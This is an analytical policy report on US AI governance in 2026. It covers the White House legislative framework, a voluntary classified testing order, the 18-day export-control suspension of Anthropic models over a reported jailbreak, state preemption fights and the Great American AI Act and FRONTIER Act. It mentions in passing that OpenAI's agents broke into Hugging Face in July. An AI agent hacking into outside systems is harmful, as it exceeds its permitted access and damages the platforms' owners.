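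CSIS criticizes the choice of Treasury to lead the clearinghouse, since most of the government's cybersecurity experts work elsewhere. It also sees Wiles's role as a sign that political judgment could outweigh technical expertise. This second worry seems overstated, because Wiles is one of several officials to be consulted about the process, and the NSA director decides which models are covered.

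Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it is narrower than the ban on such requirements that some law firms describe. Congress can still require licenses, and the government can still use its powers under other laws.

### The dispute over state law

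The order has no clause on state AI laws and mentions states only once, as possible recipients of security tools. Law firms differ on how it affects state laws. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Gibson Dunn and Ropes & Gray both see the order as setting up preemption of some state AI laws. But Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* warns developers that "State law risks remain elevated", and Lathrop GPM says state laws will be enforceable until courts rule or Congress acts.

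Jenner & Block and Lathrop GPM are almost certainly right that the June order does not preempt state laws, because an executive order cannot do so by itself and a voluntary scheme gives state laws little to conflict with. A developer can let the NSA test a model and still publish the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires. The other two firms, if Tech Jacks Solutions reports them correctly, may be reading the June order together with the December order, which does target state laws. Pillsbury discusses both orders as part of one conflict between Washington and the states.

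If a classified test showed that a model was dangerous, secrecy rules might prevent its developer from describing the result in a report required by state law. But SB 53 lets companies leave out information to protect national security, so a developer could probably obey both the secrecy rules and the state law.

### The June 12 directive

In a letter on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 was more capable. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish each customer's nationality.

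The government used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of these powers in this way. The directive did not rely on the June 2 order, so section 3(c) did not prevent it.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models.

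A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said the company had damaged the government's trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government may have had information it could not put in a letter, but it published no evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified withdrawing the models.

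Some people who usually oppose AI regulation criticized the directive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which had praised the framework, called the directive a significant escalation in "the politicization of AI". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, found it "baffling" that the administration would loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off allies from an American model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the directive was also inconsistent with a national security memorandum Trump had issued a week earlier, which was meant to ensure that no company could cut the US government off from an AI system it depends on. Some allied governments were relying on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems when they lost access.

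The government let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners. OpenAI might not have seen this request as entirely voluntary after the government had imposed controls on Anthropic's models.

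### Testing arrangements by autumn

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary testing scheme ordered in June. The scheme is separate from the recommendations sent to Congress in March, although headlines called it an "AI framework". The administration did not publish it, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret.

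By then there was more reason to want testing, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. At the end of September, after a meeting with Trump, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised to monitor their models' abilities, prevent the models from hacking into systems, hire outside auditors and have independent board committees review progress.

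| Arrangement | Companies | Who does the checking | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the Commerce Department's CAISI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | CAISI | National security risks before release |
| August testing scheme | Not disclosed | Federal agencies, using classified tests | Hacking ability |
| September joint commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Outside auditors hired by the companies | The companies' safety controls |

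None of these arrangements lets the government block a release. Trump called the September commitment "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the commitment in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI open.

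The companies set their first deadlines in early December. Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, even if the audit took two years. An audit that a company pays for may also be less critical than one by the government.

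The White House had also publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for government review. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already doing so. The pressure on Meta shows that the White House has influence over companies, but also that a voluntary system is limited, because a large developer can stay out of it for months.

### Did the light-touch policy survive?

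In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described a "sea change" and a White House preparing to be a "gatekeeper" for powerful models. After Trump signed the June order, Marotta, writing for the law firm K&L Gates, called it a "pivotal shift". On this reading, the administration abandoned its light-touch policy once it saw what a frontier model could do. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", but sixteen months later the government was writing classified tests for new models.

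CSIS argues the policy survived. The June order asks companies to do voluntarily what most of the large ones already did under their agreements with CAISI, and CSIS doubts it will change how they deal with the government. The industry also won the last round of negotiations, when the window shrank from 90 days to 30. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, formerly Vance's counsel, called that a "minor win" for technology companies, but added that the order was otherwise much the same as earlier drafts the industry had complained about.

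CSIS is right about the order, and the September commitment also fits its reading. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and wrote no new rules even after the Hugging Face attack. The June 12 directive is much harder to reconcile with that reading, because a light-touch government would not normally make a company withdraw a product used by millions without publishing a standard the company had failed to meet.

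The administration still objected to binding rules but no longer accepted that companies alone should decide when to release a model. This may be worse for developers than regulation, because a licensing law would let a company read the standard, submit evidence and appeal a refusal. In June, Anthropic instead received a letter without details and negotiated for 18 days. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute.

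### The March recommendations after Mythos

Without waiting for Congress, the June order carries out one of the framework's recommendations, that national security agencies should understand frontier models. It also fits the request not to create a new regulator, because the NSA, CISA and Treasury already existed and none of them can write binding rules for developers under the order. The White House dropped Hassett's idea of licensing models like medicines, which would have been harder to reconcile with that request.

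The order fits less well with the White House's preference for "industry-led standards", because the NSA director, not an industry group, decides which models count as covered. The departure is modest, since developers can ignore the director's decision.

The export directive contradicts the framework more directly. In March, the White House wanted existing agencies to "support development and deployment" of AI and companies to face a "minimally burdensome" standard. In June, an existing agency stopped the deployment of one of the country's most advanced models. The 18 days without its best models almost certainly cost Anthropic far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

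It is less clear whether the directive contradicts the framework's section on censorship. The government pressured an AI company over what its model would tell users, but it gave security as the reason, and the section is mainly about partisan or ideological pressure.

The episode did not change the White House's position on preemption, and it strengthens the argument that the federal government should handle the gravest risks. But it weakens the argument for preempting state safety laws without replacing them, because the administration sometimes wanted to stop a release and had no law written for that purpose. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing such a law.

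## Democratic and progressive opposition and the "term sheet" defence

Any federal AI law would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and most Democrats who commented on the framework in March disliked it. They complained that the White House wanted to take power from the states while asking too little of AI companies, though few opposed a national standard in principle. Supporters replied that the critics had mistaken an opening offer for a finished plan.

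### Democrats in Congress

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw "some steps in the right direction" in the framework. But in his office's *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework* (2026), he also compared it to the administration's cybersecurity strategy, which he called "several pages of broad goals, all of them short on substance".

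Warner supported the request that national security agencies plan for the dangers of advanced AI. However, he said the Intelligence Committee had passed bills requiring similar work two years in a row, and that Trump's allies in Congress had killed the provisions both times. He also criticized the White House for ignoring AI-generated disinformation. He did not say what Congress should do about it, and a law against false political content would face a First Amendment challenge.

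Rep. Josh Gottheimer praised the framework's goals on child safety and energy costs but called it a "half-measure". In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026), he said that "voluntary standards won't do the trick" and asked for safety rules on AI models and agents.

Maria Cantwell was more open to negotiation. In December she had attacked Trump's order for threatening states with "lawsuits and funding cuts", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). A week after the framework came out, she said it "identifies key areas to address" and that she was committed to developing a federal standard. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) called this the first credible sign that bipartisan talks were possible. But Cantwell endorsed none of the recommendations. She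 wanted a standard that would assure people AI is safe and reliable, which would probably require more of developers than the White House had proposed.

### The House commission and the repeal bill

House Democrats set up their own commission on AI two days before Trump signed the December order. According to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), the commission's co-chairs are Gottheimer, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and its task for 2026 was to build the party's expertise on AI policy.

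In June the co-chairs rejected the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt certain state AI laws for three years. They said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the bill "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for a productive dialogue. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between those who wanted to compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

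Democrats agreed more easily on opposing the December order. On the day the framework came out, Don Beyer of Virginia and dozens of House colleagues introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8031* (2026), to repeal the order. Brian Schatz led the Senate version, which has five Democratic cosponsors, according to Maui Now. The senators said they wanted to keep states from losing federal money because of their AI laws, according to the Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*.

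The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and Trump would presumably have vetoed it. Its official title mentions only the repeal of the order, although *Prepping For White House's Proposed AI Framework*, by the lawyers Bregman and Mendelsohn (2026), describes it as barring federal preemption of state AI laws. Congress could still preempt state laws by statute, and Beyer did not rule that out. He said that states must keep their powers "until federal action ensures safe and responsible AI development" (Axios, *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states*, 2026).

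### The promise to children, artists and communities

In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities*, published by Tech Policy Press on April 3, Carson compares the framework with the December order. He considers Trump's promises in the order a concession to the groups that had helped defeat preemption twice in 2025, and argues that the White House broke its word to all of them.

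Carson says a state could still punish someone for sharing child sexual abuse images, but could not check before a model's release whether the developer had trained it on them. This is likely if the carve-outs are read narrowly, but on a broad reading the state could argue that its check was one of the "particular laws to protect children".

He objects that leaving copyright to the courts sets poorly paid artists against companies with "limitless cash". This is a real disadvantage, though authors can share the cost by suing as a group. The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement shows that such suits can succeed, at least over piracy.

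His argument about communities is stronger. He writes that even if technology companies build or buy their own power, the data-center boom raises the cost of transmission lines, fuel and land, and households pay part of it. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge covers the companies' own power lines but not higher fuel prices.

Carson concludes that preemption would constrain lawmakers "for decades". Congress could repeal it at any time, but the White House did not propose an end date, and Congress has left Section 230 mostly intact for 30 years.

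### Consumer protection, civil rights and labor

Progressive groups worry about losing state laws on many subjects the White House barely mentions. In Public Citizen's *Trump Releases ‘Disgraceful’ AI Framework to Serve Big Tech*, Robert Weissman, the consumer group's co-president, lists state efforts on algorithms in health care and criminal justice, worker monitoring, and AI surveillance. The White House did not propose federal rules to replace them. Kraus points out that it offered some privacy protections for children but none for adults.

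The most detailed objections from unions and consumer groups came in June, in Demand Progress' letter *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Its more than 100 signatories included the public employees' union AFSCME, the American Federation of Teachers, the Service Employees International Union and the Consumer Federation of America. Their main argument also applies to the framework, because both the act and the framework would stop states from regulating AI development.

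Supporters of the draft say states could still regulate how companies deploy AI. The signers reply that the distinction between deployment and development "falls apart" in practice. If a state bans chatbots from helping users build biological weapons, they argue, a developer can comply only by training its model to refuse. The developer can then claim that the state is regulating development.

This argument is partly right. Developers can also block dangerous answers with filters, though the signers consider these a weak last line of defense. Many state rules apply to businesses that use models. A lender can obey a state ban on discriminatory lending by choosing different software, without changing how anyone trains a model.

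The signers also expect companies to use preemption to make enforcement too expensive. An attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case rather than spend years in court against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This fear has some support in Colorado, which agreed to pause enforcement of its AI law before any judge had found a problem with it.

The groups would accept a federal floor that states could build on, but they would accept the loss of state laws only if Congress first offered "far stronger protections" in each area. Some of the groups were inconsistent about what the draft offered. On June 4 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, said the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". Two weeks later it signed the letter, which acknowledges that the draft includes transparency duties for the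 largest developers and money for worker training.

### The charge of favoritism

Weissman called the framework "an extraordinary payback" to technology companies that had donated to Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom. Rep. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, said it was "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

Companies gave Trump money and wanted preemption, but that does not prove that the money led to the policy. The industry had also made its case openly, and many people with no financial stake in AI find the argument against a patchwork of state laws convincing. The companies also did not get everything they wanted. The White House refused to ask Congress to declare AI training on copyrighted works legal, which Kraus thinks is the framework's greatest threat to them.

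Weissman also exaggerates when he says the framework aims to preempt "all state laws and rules dealing with AI", which ignores the carve-outs.

### Republican governors and state officials

Some of the strongest criticism came from Republicans in state government. In June, the White House and its allies in Congress were looking for ways to revive preemption, possibly by attaching it to an online safety bill. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida responded that preemption without "a sensible federal framework is just an amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). His own AI bill of rights had failed because the Florida House sided with Trump and refused to hear it.

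Governor Spencer Cox of Utah took a milder position in February, before the framework came out. He supported Trump's goal of American leadership in AI but defended states' right to regulate it, especially to protect minors, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026).

The White House had already put pressure on Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, had introduced a transparency bill for the largest developers, with penalties capped at $1 million. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) reports that the administration called the bill unfixable in a one-line memo and that it died without a vote. A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. Fiefia said it was especially important to defend states' rights when a fellow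 Republican was in power, according to The Next Web (2026).

The pressure also made consumer advocates distrust the promised exemptions. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) cited reports that David Sacks had personally called lawmakers in Utah and Florida to try to stop bills on AI and children's safety. It called the exemptions either "written in a tricky way or a flat out lie". That accusation is too strong for the framework's text, but states have reason to want the exemptions spelled out in a statute.

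In June, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), published a letter opposing the Great American AI Act, signed by about 200 state lawmakers of both parties from more than 40 states. Fiefia and Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania Republican who has sponsored a bill on chatbot safeguards, both signed it. Pennycuick had told NPR in March that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it takes too long.

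In November 2025, before the framework existed, 36 state attorneys general also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*). But not all attorneys general object to preemption in principle. Colorado's Phil Weiser, a Democrat, told Congress that the best system would preempt state authority in most areas and let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, told NPR that the framework was an improvement on the ten-year moratorium, which he had found "really, genuinely scary".

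Weiser and DeSantis, who agree on little else, both want effective federal rules before states lose their own. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the framework, describes a consensus after the moratorium fight that there should be no preemption without a national framework. The disagreement is now mostly about how much a federal law must contain to justify overriding state laws.

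### What the polls show

Both sides can find support in opinion polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's *AI Topline* also shows which level of government people want to take the lead.

| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
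| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Federal government should take the lead | 52% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| State governments should take the lead | 15% | 15% | 21% | 15% |
| Not sure who should lead | 33% | 28% | 30% | 37% |

People who want the federal government to lead outnumber those who want the states to lead by more than three to one, which helps the White House. But someone can want Washington to lead without wanting it to stop states from adding their own rules. Even most Republicans want more regulation, while the White House wants a "minimally burdensome" standard.

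Preemption itself was unpopular in a November 2025 poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against it. The institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% opposed a provision in a military spending bill that would block state AI regulation, and 19% supported it. The question combined two issues, so some respondents may have objected mainly to putting AI policy in a military bill.

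The White House's opposition to a new regulator also seems unpopular. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that a survey of voters in political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. None of these polls shows how much voters care about AI compared with prices or health care.

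### Chilson's term sheet

The framework also had organized support. On March 24, four days after its release, representatives of more than 30 organizations urged Congress to adopt it, in a letter published by Independent Women (2026). They warned that the United States could lose its lead to China without a consistent national standard, and blamed a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists" for restrictive state bills. The signers included Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association.

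Business groups responded similarly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) welcomed the prospect of clarity for companies of all sizes. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro (2026) praised the White House for addressing public concerns without stifling innovation.

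Neil Chilson, now head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made the most developed defence of the framework. In an April 8 essay, he argues that critics who call it empty have misunderstood what kind of document it is. He compares it to a term sheet, which parties to a complex business deal exchange early on to outline what they want. He adds that the framework is specific, because each of its seven sections concerns a dispute already under way in Congress.

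Chilson names bills for only two of the sections, but Kraus, who is more critical of the framework, identifies bills that match most of the others.

| Section of the framework | Related bills pending in early April 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Children | KOSA, COPPA 2.0, KIDS Act | Chilson |
| Communities | SPEED Act, AI Fraud Accountability Act, three small-business bills | Kraus |
| Creators | NO FAKES Act, TRAIN Act | Chilson |
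| Free speech | None named; the JAWBONE Act followed in June | |
| Innovation | SANDBOX Act, AI-Ready Data Act | Kraus |
| Workforce | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Kraus |
| State law | None named; Senator Blackburn had a discussion draft | |

Chilson also answers the charge of partisanship by pointing out that both parties have bills on deepfakes of children and on scams against older people. He says the carve-outs leave states more power than the Constitution requires, and denies that developers would get immunity from lawsuits.

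He cites the March 24 letter as evidence of broad support and describes its signers as a coalition that includes consumer groups and small-business advocates, but does not mention that he signed it himself. Most of the groups favor free markets and light regulation, so the letter shows that the framework had united that side, but not that it had won over anyone else.

Other analysts also see the framework as the start of a negotiation. CSET calls it an "opening move", expects both the White House and Congress to shift, and thinks Congress is unlikely to pass it unchanged. The Foundation for American Innovation calls it an "anchor for negotiations" but says it lacks "several essential elements". The R Street Institute considers it a better starting point than Blackburn's draft.

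These supporters want different things from the negotiation, so a change that satisfied one might disappoint the other. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to add transparency duties for frontier developers. R Street worries that the proposals on online safety, copyright and speech could conflict with the First Amendment if Congress is careless.

### How well the comparison fits

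In a business deal, a term sheet summarizes the main terms before the parties pay lawyers to write the full contract. Most of it is usually not binding. For example, an investor might offer $5 million for 20% of a start-up and ask for a seat on its board. The founders can ask for $6 million or refuse to give up the seat.

The term sheet comparison answers the common complaint that four pages is too short, because nobody expects a term sheet to contain the full text of a contract.

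But a term sheet normally states what an investor will pay as well as what they will receive. The White House lists the powers that states should lose but says little about the national standard they would get in exchange. The framework's connection to existing bills does not supply this detail, because the White House rarely says which of them it supports. For instance, the framework covers the same subject as KOSA, but the White House seems to reject that bill's duty of care.

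It is also not obvious who the other party to the negotiation is. Republican leaders already supported the White House, and Speaker Johnson signaled within a week that he planned to turn the framework into law, according to *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* (Saubestre, 2026). AI & Tech Brief calculated that a bill would need at least seven Senate Democrats, plus one more for every Republican who refused to support it. Bregman and Mendelsohn thought Josh Hawley might refuse.

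The states would give up the most, but they have no vote in Congress. Chilson is right that the Constitution lets Congress preempt state laws without the states' consent. But governors and attorneys general can lobby their members of Congress, as they did before the 99-1 vote in 2025.

The White House's offer to Democrats was real but limited. In Kraus's view, the recommendations that demand the most of industry are those on parental controls, children's privacy and mental health, electricity costs, and cooperation with national security agencies. Many Democrats want all of these. But in discussing the Great American AI Act, the signers of the June union and consumer letter argued that Congress can pass worthwhile measures "on their own merits" without preemption. Congress could pass much of the framework this way too. The Senate Judiciary Committee, for example, approved the NO FAKES Act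 without a broad ban on state AI laws.

Chilson could reply that Democrats controlled neither chamber, so they needed Republican leaders to schedule votes and Trump to sign the bill. White House support for a children's bill was therefore worth something to them.

According to Bregman and Mendelsohn, Kratsios described preemption as give-and-take, with exceptions for child safety and state purchases. But these exceptions only reduce what the White House is asking for. A state that keeps control of its own AI purchases gains nothing, because it already had that control.

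Democrats also had little reason to hurry. Bregman and Mendelsohn suggested in April that Democrats might prefer to negotiate after the midterm elections, when the party could hold a majority in at least one chamber. State laws would stay in force in the meantime.

The administration's later conduct supports Chilson's reading better than the framework's text does. In June, it offered to accept KOSA and federal age verification in return for preemption, which went well beyond what it had written in March.

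## What became of the recommendations in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, though members of both parties had proposed several. Most included some of the preemption the White House wanted, but also binding duties for frontier developers, which it had not asked for. As the year went on, the main House sponsors offered to override fewer state laws.

### Why the Senate needs a deal

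Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2026, seven short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Even the data-center electricity bill, which almost every House member had supported, failed in the Senate for this reason.

Republicans could have abolished the filibuster with a simple majority vote, but a later Democratic majority would also have benefited from the change. As long as the rule stands, Republicans can pass preemption only by including something that at least some Democrats want.

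### Senator Blackburn's draft

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act on March 18, two days before the framework came out. Despite its name, the draft differed sharply from what the White House wanted. Both documents call for a national standard to override some state laws. Blackburn's draft would have replaced state laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and on digital replicas with federal rules.

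Blackburn's draft would preempt less state law than the White House wanted and require much more of companies. It includes a duty of care for AI developers, safety reporting for frontier developers, and a rule that unauthorized training on copyrighted works is not fair use. It would also repeal Section 230 and let people sue developers over defective AI products.

Blackburn had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, so her draft showed what one skeptical Republican wanted in return for preemption. Its breadth was a weakness, because the copyright rule alone gave every major AI developer a reason to oppose the bill, and the repeal of Section 230 gave social media companies one too.

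### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, two days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Two more House members from each party joined them.

The draft takes a lot from the framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists provisions on AI fraud, federal datasets, AI education and labor market research, all subjects the White House had raised. The draft's free-speech section has the same title as the framework's, but it only orders a study of government pressure on AI companies and of ways for people to seek redress. The draft does not cover children's safety, copyright or household electricity bills.

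DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the sponsors also included several earlier bipartisan bills in the draft. One would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, a permanent legal basis. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, about what Obernolte had said it needed. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill.

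For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and ordinary lawsuits could continue. The draft is narrower than section VII of the framework, in which the White House also asked Congress to stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI and from penalizing developers for other people's misuse. Most of Colorado's law on automated decisions would probably survive, because it mainly covers landlords, employers and others who use such software.

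The draft would override the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the text does not distinguish this from preemption. Trahan's office (2026) also named two other affected California laws. AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. A federal laboratory would write voluntary standards to replace the compulsory watermarks.

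Congress might later extend or remove the three-year limit. In 1998 it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. But without another act of Congress, states could regulate AI development again after the three years ended.

### Audits of the largest developers

The draft departs furthest from the framework in the duties it would place on developers. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan for catastrophic risks. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone might soon die or be seriously hurt. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce the rules.

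Large developers would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. The second check is important because a company could perfectly follow a weak plan. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would happen twice a year.

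People could not sue an auditor over losses from a model it had audited. That might persuade more firms to do the work, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful. CAISI could still revoke the license of an auditor that lacked independence or used obsolete methods.

The draft would bar employers from retaliating against employees who report violations of federal AI law, and a company that fired such an employee would owe them twice the lost pay. With this provision, the draft includes some version of all four measures that safety advocates had found missing from the framework.

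The sponsors also went beyond the "non-regulatory methods" the White House wanted for workers. Their proposal would require an employer announcing a mass layoff to disclose whether AI was a "substantial factor" and estimate its share of the job losses.

### Opposition from both parties

The House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups later opposed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

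Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophes and loss of control over AI, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", Roll Call reports.

By that test, the draft does fairly well on frontier safety, because its audits are stronger than what SB 53 requires. It does worse on other subjects. If a state required developers to train chatbots not to encourage self-harm, the draft could override that rule without creating a federal one.

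Some conservatives objected too. Rep. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Obernolte and Trahan therefore could not rely on a united Republican party to make up for lost Democratic votes.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier-safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it in July with the same four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23.

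The bill covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would need about 3,200 years for this, so a developer with 10,000 of them would need about four months. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three groups of developers, each with its own duties and those of the groups above it in the table:

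| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have an outside body continually assess its safety measures |

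The thresholds are meant to spare small companies, but they would also exempt a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned only $40 million from needing a safety plan, however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary does not mention a power to lower them. This could become a problem because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

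The outside body would check whether a very large developer had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could permit a lot of risk. For example, on a simple calculation, a model that would bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion.

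### Narrower preemption and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" could be read as leaving existing laws alone. California's rule on training-data summaries would probably survive this time, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

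The bill also settles one of the framework's main ambiguities. It preserves state "laws protecting minors" without requiring them to be generally applicable, so a state could keep a child-safety law written only for chatbots.

The bill departs further from the framework on federal power than the June draft did. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could write binding rules for frontier developers. The White House had asked Congress not to create a "new federal rulemaking body". The sponsors could argue that the new official would work inside an existing department, but the job would largely consist of the rulemaking the White House wanted to avoid.

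The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An outside body that decided a model posed such a risk, for example because it could help someone make a deadly virus, would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order would expire after 45 days unless a final one replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

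Under the bill, each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers are strong, but the bill would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it received an export-control letter that did not explain the security concern.

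### A better reception, but no vote

The changes won over some critics. Charlie Bullock, who had called the June draft "net-negative", thought the new bill, the FRONTIER Act, "meaningfully better". Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after opposing the draft. It also reports that Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements.

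Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, praised the bill in terms close to the White House's, saying that uniform standards are better than a patchwork of fifty state laws (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte).

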